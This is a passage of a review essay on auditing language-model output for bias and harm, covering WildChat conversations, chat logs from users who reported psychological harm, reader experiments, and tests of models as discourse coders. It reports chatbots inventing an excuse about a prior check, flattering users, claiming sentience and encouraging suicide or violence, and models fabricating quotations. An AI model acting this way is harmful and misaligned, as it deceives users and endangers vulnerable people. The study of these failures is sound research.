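| Read, then count | Tests how common an unexpected pattern is | The count may measure something else, and nobody looks for patterns missing from the texts read |
| Count, then read | Finds out what a measured difference consists of | Readers miss whatever the count missed |
| Both independently | Agreement is stronger evidence | It costs more, and the reader's sample may be too small for rare patterns |

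In *If on a Winter's Night Two Researchers*, Marchi and Taylor (2009) used an experiment combining corpus and discourse analysis to question whether agreement between methods guarantees a valid finding, as researchers often assume. Agreement means little if one analyst has already seen the other's results. Even a reader and a programmer who work separately might both search Llama's records only for "marijuana" and overlook "cannabis".

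## Evidence from real conversations and from users

Researchers wrote the prompts for almost all the outputs discussed so far and usually stopped after one answer, but real users often continue the conversation. One user asked ChatGPT for the driver page for an Acer laptop, kept getting the wrong link, and complained, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister." ChatGPT apologised and wrote that the link "may have changed since I last checked". This wording presupposes an earlier check, but ChatGPT hadn't made one.

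*I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) identifies 24 conversations in which users kept returning to an error, and analyses parts of six of them turn by turn. Erdal argues that ChatGPT's replies mirror the way the user treats it. If the user demands an explanation, ChatGPT produces something that sounds like one, although the model has no memory of why it generated the earlier answer. An auditor who sent the first request a thousand times could estimate how often ChatGPT gives a wrong link, but would never see the invented excuse, which came only after the user complained.

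Erdal's examples come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 1,039,785 transcripts in the collection, dated April 2023 to May 2024, of which 478,498 are in English. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced the collection, reports that users often don't make clear what they want and need several turns to get it. They also change the subject. One user asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed and then asked for PHP code, a combination few auditors would think to write.

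WildChat has its own biases. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls it probably the best public dataset of its kind, but notes that people used its chatbots through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, so they were probably more technical than the average user. Heavy users are also over-represented. *Trust No Bot* (2024) adds that the way WildChat collects conversations may attract people with sensitive or forbidden requests.

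### Turning a difficulty into a personal responsibility

*Why do I flake at the last minute?* (2025), an article in *Discourse Studies*, examines conversations in which people ask chatbots to help them understand themselves. It samples these from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public collection, and analyzes their tenor, which is the relationship that wording sets up between speaker and listener. The article argues that the conversations reflect and reproduce neoliberal discourses of emotional regulation and personal responsibility. "Neoliberal" here refers to the idea that individuals should manage their own feelings and performance, whatever their circumstances.

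Some replies printed in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which deals with a different dataset, show how tone and advice can do this. The user is procrastinating and wants to chat. One reply agrees to chat but adds, "Sometimes our most meaningful growth happens when we push through resistance." It then suggests that "we" use the conversation to explore why the user is avoiding the task. It sounds like a friendly coach, but it treats the problem as something inside the user and doesn't ask whether the task is unreasonable or the user is exhausted. Another reply offers to talk about hobbies so that the user can go back to work "with a refreshed mindset", which makes even the break a way to get more done. A third, more relaxed reply says that procrastination "happens to the best of us" and offers to talk about anything.

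The user may already have accepted this view of the problem. Someone who asks "Why do I flake?" presupposes that they do flake and looks for the cause in themselves. Personal advice also has to focus on what one person can change, since a chatbot can't change anyone's working hours. Conversations where the user mentions an outside cause would be better evidence. If a user says they cancel plans because they work twelve-hour shifts and the chatbot recommends a better calendar, it has turned a problem with working hours into one of self-management.

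To estimate how often this happens, an analyst could take a random sample of these conversations, mark whether each reply blames the user's habits, other people, work, money or health, and compare the replies with the causes the user had mentioned. The conversations would be difficult to find, because a search for "why do I" would also return "why do I get a syntax error" and would miss people who describe a problem without asking a question. The analyst would also need to limit how many conversations came from any one user. Human advice columns would be a useful comparison.

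In *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*, Zappavigna (2025) has already used a corpus to study tenor in chatbots' refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals tend to open with an apology and then moralise, telling users what is "important" and "not appropriate". Software can easily count those phrases. Advice that makes people responsible for their own difficulties has less predictable wording, so someone would have to read more of it before knowing what to count.

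### Chat logs from 19 people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied far longer exchanges. They collected logs from users who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or from those users' relatives, partly through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The 19 logs they used contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was about 82, so the longer half of the conversations must contain more than 90% of the messages.

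Five of the researchers first read samples of the logs and three complete logs. The team, which included a psychiatrist, drew up 53 codes for kinds of message and later cut them to 28. One code is for users who express suicidal thoughts, and another is for chatbots that claim to be sentient. Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each code, with the three preceding messages as context. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for those about harm.

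To check the labels, members of the team coded 560 messages without seeing Gemini's answers. Overall, kappa was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between Gemini and the human majority, but agreement varied widely between codes. For messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its abilities, Gemini's kappa was 0.08, barely better than chance, so the results for that code mean very little.

Two researchers also checked every message Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicide and 82 of 133 for violence. This removed false alarms but couldn't recover messages Gemini had missed, so the true numbers are probably higher.

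Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people who are already attached to a chatbot may write more.

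The paper's headline figure for sycophancy is less informative. The paper gives it as more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another, and both figures include messages that summarise what the user has just said. Such summaries make up 36.3% of all chatbot messages, but therapists use them too, so someone has to read each one to tell whether the chatbot is checking its understanding or inflating the user's idea. In one exchange, the chatbot recast a user's remark about stillness and sentience as "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

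The replies to users in crisis are more worrying:

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

A chatbot could respond in more than one of these ways. The paper also gives 17% for encouraging violence, probably by mistake, since that is also its figure for discouraging violence.

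One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot told him to try to bring her back first, and to attack as "retribution" if he still wanted to afterwards. "Retribution" presupposes the company had done wrong, so the chatbot accepted the delusion without stating it.

A few messages are enough to find that presupposition, but not to show how the belief developed. Another participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. A story and a sincere belief can look the same in the four messages that Gemini received at a time. Moore and colleagues revised Gemini's instructions many times to help it distinguish the two.

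All 19 logs contained delusions because the researchers excluded logs with no sign of them, so this isn't a finding. Logs from volunteers who believe that a chatbot harmed them can show that such exchanges happen and how they unfold, but not how common they are or whether the chatbot caused the delusions. To test whether it did, researchers would need logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm. If chatbots flattered those users just as often, flattery alone couldn't explain what happened to the 19 volunteers. Moore and colleagues accept most of these limits, and they don't offer their codes as a way to identify delusional conversations.

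### Readers disagree about the same stories

*Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025) asked readers what they thought of generated stories. In February 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT write 160 texts about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or "a person" doing things like buying a car or applying for jobs. They then showed a selection to 25 people, of whom nine were non-binary or transgender, eight women and eight men.

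The stories about non-binary characters angered some of the non-binary and transgender readers. One said the stories turned a person into "an object of struggle", and another found them condescending. A third thought they were inauthentic but not necessarily offensive. Two of the men saw nothing wrong with them. Several women thought the stories reduced the characters to their identity, but some didn't feel qualified to say whether this was offensive. The women also disliked the shy, emotional heroines in the stories about women, but weren't offended by them.

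Word counts would not have predicted these reactions. Gaba and colleagues recorded "resilience" 27 times in the stories about women and 21 times in those about non-binary people, but readers objected more to what the non-binary characters had to be resilient about. Those characters often faced difficulties because of their gender, such as being misgendered, while the men mostly dealt with unemployment and rejection emails.

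The interviewers asked whether ChatGPT was making assumptions about gender and whether the text could be offensive or harmful, so the answers don't show what people would have noticed on their own. Interviewees can also report their own reactions more reliably than they can predict other people's. One worried that readers who aren't trans might conclude that trans people are overly sensitive. That is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment with those readers.

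### Experiments on readers' views

The experiment on reports of police killings showed that grammar can change whom readers blame, but a model didn't write those reports. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written accounts of two historical events, including the Seattle General Strike of 1919. It compared the effects of slant that someone had requested with those of "latent" bias, which a model introduces unasked. Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that even accurate information from a chatbot that nobody had told to persuade could influence opinions. Karell calls the effects modest but thinks they could build up in frequent chatbot users.

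*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a similar effect for the summaries that appear with search results. People who saw a summary stressing the benefits or the harms of something expressed attitudes, intentions and support for policies closer to the summary's position than people who saw no summary. Attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. Nobody could detect this difference by analysing the text alone. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording, however, because a list of benefits and a list of harms contain different information.

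In the two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an assistant that suggested biased ways to continue their sentences. The attitudes they reported afterwards moved towards the assistant's position. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments did, and warnings about the bias didn't prevent the shift. The researchers attribute the effect to users partly writing the biased argument themselves. An auditor who judged the suggestions only as text to be read would therefore underestimate their influence.

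Some changes of wording have no measurable effect. In the first of two experiments in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a model replaced only emotive words in partisan news with milder synonyms. Conservative readers rated the articles no differently for bias, trustworthiness or completeness, and were no more willing to engage with the other side's view. The paper also found that models overestimate the effects of their own edits, so auditors shouldn't ask a model to predict how readers will react.

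These experiments best support inferring a text's effect on readers when the text changes who did what or which facts readers learn, and least when only the tone changes. But the experiments also measured different outcomes, and trust in an opponent's article may be harder to shift than blame for a shooting.

Auditors also have to consider the size of an effect together with how often the wording occurs and in which direction it shifts readers' views. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the framing of their source in about 15% of summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5%. With news interviews, though, negative material became neutral slightly more often than neutral material became negative. Such changes could mislead readers about a particular interview without making their view of the news more negative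 overall.

Effects on behaviour can also contradict what a close reading suggests. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* discusses a study in *Science* which found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This made users more certain that they were right and less willing to take responsibility in conflicts with others. The finding seems to contradict the claim that chatbots make people responsible for their own difficulties. Both could be true if chatbots encourage people to manage their own moods and habits while excusing how they treat others, but a single score for "responsibility" would not show this.

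Tappin argues that whether a chatbot does harm depends on what would have happened without it. Someone who complains to a chatbot about a partner might otherwise have complained to a friend who always takes their side. Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* describes people who use chatbots because they are free, fast or always available, in a system of care that often fails them. Without a chatbot's advice about managing their feelings, some of them may get no advice at all.

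None of these experiments tested flattering stereotypes, such as the Black heroine who inherits her ancestors' strength. Researchers could give some readers twenty stories with such a heroine and others twenty stories in which Black heroines change careers or fall in love. A week later, they could ask both groups to advise a Black student choosing a degree.

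## Tests of language models as discourse analysts

Close reading takes far longer than counting. The two reviewers who scored models' answers about the hairdressing salon and similar scenarios each gave 51,000 ratings and covered only 20 of the study's 100 scenarios. Several teams have therefore tested whether a language model can do the close reading.

### Three tasks for ChatGPT

Curry, Baker and Brookes (2024), in *Generative AI for corpus approaches to discourse studies*, had ChatGPT-4 repeat parts of three earlier studies, each involving one of them. In the first task, ChatGPT sorted 72 keywords from an online support group for people with diabulimia, an eating disorder in which people with diabetes take too little insulin to lose weight. Its ten categories were sensible but generic. It grouped "problem" with words for emotions, but the original analysts knew from reading the posts that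 members used it as a euphemism for diabulimia. ChatGPT had only the list of words, so a human sorting the same list would probably have missed this too.

In the second task, concordance analysis, ChatGPT received 106 lines containing the word "homosexuals" from British newspaper articles about Islam, and had to identify how many linked the two subjects. The original analyst had found eight. ChatGPT chose seven others, none relevant, including one about the length of homosexuals' index fingers. Another line mentioned a law that "encourages hatred of homosexuals". ChatGPT connected this hatred with Islam, although the line doesn't mention Islam and the article was mainly about a British law called Section 28. It also changed a word when it quoted the line. Curry and colleagues suspect that it was mixing up the contexts of separate lines. When they asked it to try again, it picked out five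 lines and then labelled each as not directly related to Islam.

In the third task, ChatGPT had to find and classify the questions in extracts from economics articles. Eight of the 42 questions it listed weren't in the texts. In one case, it had added "true?" to the end of a statement. It found 28 of the 47 questions in the original study, and agreed with that study about the purpose of only five of them.

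Models have improved greatly since then, so these error rates are a poor guide to how current ones perform. Checking for altered quotations is still worthwhile, because discourse analysts use wording as evidence. Ordinary software can do this easily by searching the source for every passage a model quotes and rejecting any that doesn't appear there word for word.

### Eight questions about October 7

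Cristiano and Giovannetti (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Support Critical Discourse Analysis?*, tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick on 30 opinion articles about Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 and its aftermath. The articles came from *The Jerusalem Post*, *The Electronic Intifada* and *The Washington Post*. Three people with experience in CDA answered eight multiple-choice questions about each article, without being told where it had appeared. Their majority answer was the standard for judging the models. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer was compared with that standard.

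| Question | Kappa among the three people | GPT-4o matched the majority | Llama 4 matched the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the article is about the attack? | 0.28 | 80% | 60% |
| Is the description of the attack positive, negative or neutral? | 0.69 | 90% | 90% |
| Who is the main agent? | 0.41 | 83% | 70% |
| Who is the main target? | 0.36 | 83% | 40% |
| What is the headline's purpose? | 0.61 | 97% | 70% |
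| How many negative terms are there? | −0.02 | 73% | 73% |
| How many euphemisms are there? | 0.15 | 67% | 50% |
| Which group does the article dehumanise? | 0.29 | 73% | 60% |

Cristiano and Giovannetti conclude that models do well on the overall structure of a text, which the first five questions cover, and less well on small features such as euphemism. GPT-4o's results fit this conclusion, but Llama's fit it less well because its worst score was on a structural question, the one about the main target.

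The three people hardly agreed about the small features either. Their agreement on negative terms was no better than chance, and on euphemisms it was only slightly better. A second agreement statistic for euphemisms, an alpha of −1.566, is below the measure's minimum, so it was probably miscalculated. A model's low score on these questions may therefore reflect a weak standard as much as a weak model.

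A high score can also be misleading. The published agreement figures imply that GPT-4o gave the same answer about negative terms in 148 of its 150 runs. The human majority chose that answer for about 22 of the 30 articles, so a program that always gave that answer without reading the articles would also have scored 73%.

The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. Both models wrongly called "mass slaughter" and "carnage" euphemisms. Both also listed "terrible blow", which Cristiano and Giovannetti count as an error, though an analyst could argue that it is a mild phrase for a massacre. The multiple-choice format hides such differences because a model and a person can both answer "between 1 and 10 euphemisms" after marking entirely different words.

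The models also had trouble with reported speech. One article quoted Yoav Gallant, then Israel's defence minister, as saying "We are fighting human animals". The models tended to attribute dehumanising language to the article even when it appeared only in a quotation, so the researchers added an instruction to consider the writer's own opinion. Without such an instruction, a model judging a chatbot could fail it for accurately reporting what a politician said.

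### Neutral names for hostile comments

In *Large Language Models and Thematic Analysis*, Breazu, Schirmer and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 look for themes in 474 YouTube comments about Roma people begging in Sweden. A human researcher had already analysed the comments. Four experts who knew the material judged that GPT-4's five themes were comparable to the researcher's and covered everything relevant.

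But the names of the themes were very different. The human researcher wrote "Cultural Racism" where GPT-4 wrote "Cultural Clash and Integration Challenges", and "Populism" and "Nativism" where GPT-4 wrote "Economic Concerns and Welfare Debates". "Racism" implies that one group is hostile to another, while a "clash" has two active sides, so someone who read only GPT-4's list might think that Swedes and Roma had been having a difficult discussion.

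In the published version, *Large Language Models and the challenge of analyzing discriminatory discourse* (2025), Breazu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's broad, neutral categories overlook the ideology in the comments. They recommend prompts based on theory and models with more cultural and political training. The human researcher drew on scholarship about racism, while GPT-4 had to find themes without any theory, so the comparison shows only what GPT-4 does by default. A sceptic might also prefer GPT-4's neutral wording in some cases, since a comment about the cost of welfare isn't necessarily nativist.

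The same journal published replies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Dr. Emily DeJeu on Using Large Language Models to Analyze Sensitive Discourse*, DeJeu objects that the study set out to explore how people and AI could work together but mostly made them compete. She also doubts that anyone can reasonably expect a model to reason from a cultural and political position as a person does, because people contest and change cultural meanings. This is a serious problem for an audit, because training a model to identify racism where Breazu and colleagues do would make its output match their readings more often but wouldn't persuade anyone who disputes those readings.

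Hidalgo Tenorio and Castro Peña (2025), in *The language of hate and the logic of algorithms*, compared AI classifications with human ones, including their own. They too found that models tend to neutralise ideological content and struggle with implicit meaning. They recommend improving annotation schemes, adding keyword analysis, and using AI to support human interpretation rather than replace it. DeJeu leaves AI's role more open. She thinks researchers should first decide whether they want a model to sharpen their own thinking or to automate part of the coding, because the two purposes need different tests.

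### Frames in news about mpox

A frame is the set of aspects of an issue that a text selects and emphasises. In *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025), two researchers read American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic, defined seven frames, and marked which of them appeared in each of 100 articles. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.57 at first and 0.84 after they discussed their disagreements and recoded the articles. Claude Sonnet 4 reached a kappa of 0.63, and two open models scored about 0.5.

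Claude therefore seems to have done slightly better than the people did before their discussion. But the human figures measure agreement between two people, while Claude's measures its agreement with the final labels of one of them. The "alternative annotator test" of Calderon, Reichart and Dror, which *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) cites, allows a fairer comparison. It omits one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted person does.

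Claude's results also varied widely around its average. Its kappa was 0.95 for a frame about racial disparities and the stigmatising name "monkeypox", but 0.42 for one about how strongly the authorities should respond. The human coders also found the second frame harder, with a first-round kappa of 0.48, compared with 0.74 for the frame about race. Discussion raised their kappa on the second frame to 0.74, whereas human feedback did not significantly improve the models' results.

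Kunjar and colleagues also had a model write its own list of frames. It produced 11, which matched five of the seven human ones. The model's frame "Global health cooperation" resembles the human frame "Global relations", but the human frame also includes calls for countries to put their own interests first. When the same model labelled articles using each list, the labels differed, so an auditor shouldn't assume that categories with similar names are interchangeable.

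### Models from 2026

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, tested newer ones in April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model read 150 invented statements attributed to refugees and chose the speaker's main unmet need from nine categories. Some of this work required inferences similar to those in CDA, although the task itself was not CDA.

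Two experienced human coders agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.938. (Alpha, like kappa, corrects for agreement by chance.) Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.922 against the final human labels, and 32 of the 46 model configurations passed 0.80, a common threshold for reliable coding. Letting a model reason before it answered raised its alpha substantially, from 0.651 to 0.838 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

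Some models had more trouble identifying discrimination. If clinic staff turn a refugee away because of her ethnicity, the codebook gives discrimination as the main need. Six of the 14 models that Marston and colleagues examined closely were weak at identifying it and tended to choose the service denied, such as medical treatment. This mistake presents the staff's refusal as a shortage of medicine, so it removes the agent, much as "three protesters died" does. However, the result rests on only 19 statements. A model needed 18 right to count as strong, and one with 15 right counted as weak.

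Nearly all of the 14 also made disproportionately many errors about physical safety, which the speakers often only implied. None was good at using the category "Other" for needs that fit no other category. Auditors who give a judge a fixed list of harms can therefore expect it to put unfamiliar harms into the nearest category.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the statements in English from the researchers' outlines, and real interviews are likely to be messier. Marston and colleagues also disclose an interest, because the organisation behind the study has built AI coding into its own survey software. Still, the overall scores are high enough that ChatGPT's performance on a concordance in 2023 is not a good reason to rule out using language models as readers.

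### A judge with the writer's assumptions

An audit can be circular even when the model acting as judge is accurate on a test set. If a model has learned from American news that "officer-involved shooting" is a neutral phrase, it will use the phrase when it writes about the police and may not flag it when it judges another model's report. The audit will then find little bias because both models treat the phrase as neutral. Running the judge again won't help, since it will probably give the same answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both used their own models as the main judge in their tests of political bias.

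Such assumptions can affect how models read accounts of real people's lives. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small open models summarise 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives, and list each person's core values. One Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive experiences of white people, and a model summarised this as "hatred for white people". Another interviewee talked about doing well at school before family problems contributed to an addiction, and a model wrote that his whole life had revolved around addiction.

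The researchers then gave the models the same interviews with one added sentence about the speaker's race and gender. When that sentence identified the speaker as a Black man, all three models listed personal growth or self-awareness less often. One Llama model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Only the added sentence had changed, so the differences came from the models' associations with each group.

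Subbiah and colleagues note that many of the shifts they measured were small. The interviews were confidential, so they couldn't send them to the largest commercial models. They also studied summaries rather than verdicts on bias, so their results make it plausible that model judges have a shared slant but don't measure it. The values the models found most often were resilience, family and personal growth, and resilience is also common in stories written by chatbots. A model judge that finds resilience in most lives may not detect the pattern when another model makes nearly every Black heroine resilient.

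Assumptions can also come from the prompt. Periñán-Pascual (2025), in *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Interpreting Emotions*, had a Mistral model interpret emotion words in 631 YouTube comments on a *Guardian* video about Brexit. The prompt described the video, which argued that leaving the European Union could be "a huge mistake" and lead to "fresh attacks on workers' rights". The description provides useful context, but it might also lead a model to read an angry Leave supporter as misinformed. Repeating the analysis with a description of a pro-Leave video would test this.

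### Remedies

Using judges from different developers is the easiest remedy, but it works only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 30% of the cases and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same case only 2.7% of the time. That figure rises to 30% if similar training data has led them to miss the same cases, and their agreement will then make wrong results look reliable.

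The results from Marston and colleagues suggest both situations occur. Five of the six models that were weak at recognising discrimination came from OpenAI, while all four of Google's were strong, so adding a Google judge to an OpenAI one would probably have helped. It would have helped much less with physical safety, which was difficult for models from all three developers in that group.

Judges can also disagree because they follow different rules. Research described by the Annenberg School for Communication found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral moderation system treated slurs as harmful even in sentences like "All [slur] are great people", while other systems seemed to base their ratings on the sentence's overall sentiment. A majority vote would hide this disagreement, which an auditor has to settle in the written standard.

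Auditors can adapt Subbiah and colleagues' experiment to test a judge by giving it the same passage twice, once about a Black woman and once about a white woman, and checking whether its score changes. This would reveal a judge that treats the two groups differently, but not one that overlooks a phrase such as "officer-involved shooting" regardless of whom the passage is about.

Only people who don't share the judge's assumption can detect that kind of error, so human-coded test sets are the most important remedy. Each group needs its own set, because a judge's error rates can differ between groups. Three psychology researchers compared summaries with eight of the full interviews and rated one Llama model's accuracy at 3.54 out of 4 for women but 2.71 for men. A single average would have hidden this difference, though eight interviews are too few to establish it.

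The sets also have to contain enough examples of the feature. Kunjar and colleagues suggest hand-coding 50 to 100 articles, but only nine of their own 100 had the frame about personal stories. A judge that found eight of those nine could have a true detection rate from about 52% to nearly 100%. For rare features, auditors should search for extra examples and keep them separate from the random sample they use to estimate how common the feature is. Coders should include members of the groups described and, for political topics, people with opposed views.

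Auditors should also report disagreement instead of averaging the answers. When Cristiano and Giovannetti's three annotators each gave a different answer to a question whose answers had no natural order, the answer from the annotator with the most expertise in CDA became the standard. This happened only nine times, but four of those cases concerned who the main target was in an article about October 7 and its aftermath, and readers' views of the conflict might affect how they answer that question.

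Their paper also gives a softer score, which credits a model with the share of people who chose each of its answers. On this measure, GPT-4o's score for the main target falls from 0.83 to 0.60. Because people disagreed, even a model that always chose the most popular human answer would have scored only 0.84. Publishing that maximum beside the model's score would let readers separate the model's errors from the difficulty of the question.

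### Can anyone delegate interpretation?

Kunjar and colleagues expect that people will have to check models' readings however good the models become. They argue that interpretation involves resolving differences through discussion, as their two coders did. A reader who discusses a case may revise the definition as well as the label, and can explain the change to someone who objects. Hidalgo Tenorio and Castro Peña also want human judgement to guide the analysis, so that CDA keeps its critical and ethical basis.

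Marston and colleagues also want people to review sensitive cases, but they give the best argument for delegating more. They note that the realistic alternative to a model is often a busy member of staff with little training and no second coder. A model that has passed a good test may be more consistent than that person. They didn't test any such staff, so this is a reasonable guess rather than a finding. It fits the salon study, in which the two human reviewers often disagreed.

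However, consistency can make errors worse. A tired reader's mistakes may be scattered, while a model can repeat the same mistake about the same group in thousands of texts. People have systematic biases too, but two readers with different backgrounds are less likely to share a bias than two copies of a model are.

Much of the dispute depends on what "interpretation" means. Someone has to decide that putting "surprisingly" before praise for a woman is worth objecting to, and defend that decision to the developer. Finding the next 5,000 examples takes less judgement, and a model that has passed a test on human-coded examples can reasonably do it.

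The evidence supports delegating these tasks:

- **Finding relevant texts.** Every model in the mpox study did this well, with a kappa of at least 0.80. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.90, slightly better than Claude, so an auditor may not need a language model at all.
- **Applying a clear definition.** Kunjar and colleagues recommend delegating a category if two people reach a kappa above 0.6 on their first attempt, provided that the model then does well on the same texts.
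- **Describing overall structure.** GPT-4o usually identified the main agent and the headline's purpose, but Llama's results show that each model needs its own test.
- **Suggesting candidates.** A model can list possible euphemisms for a person to accept or reject. It takes a moment to reject "carnage", though someone must also read texts in which the model found nothing.

The evidence doesn't support letting a model choose the categories or make the final decision about euphemism, dehumanisation or implied discrimination. None of these tests checked whether a model notices what a text leaves out, such as when no refugee speaks in an article about refugees. A current model could probably answer "Does any refugee speak?" correctly for thousands of articles, but someone would have to think of the question first.
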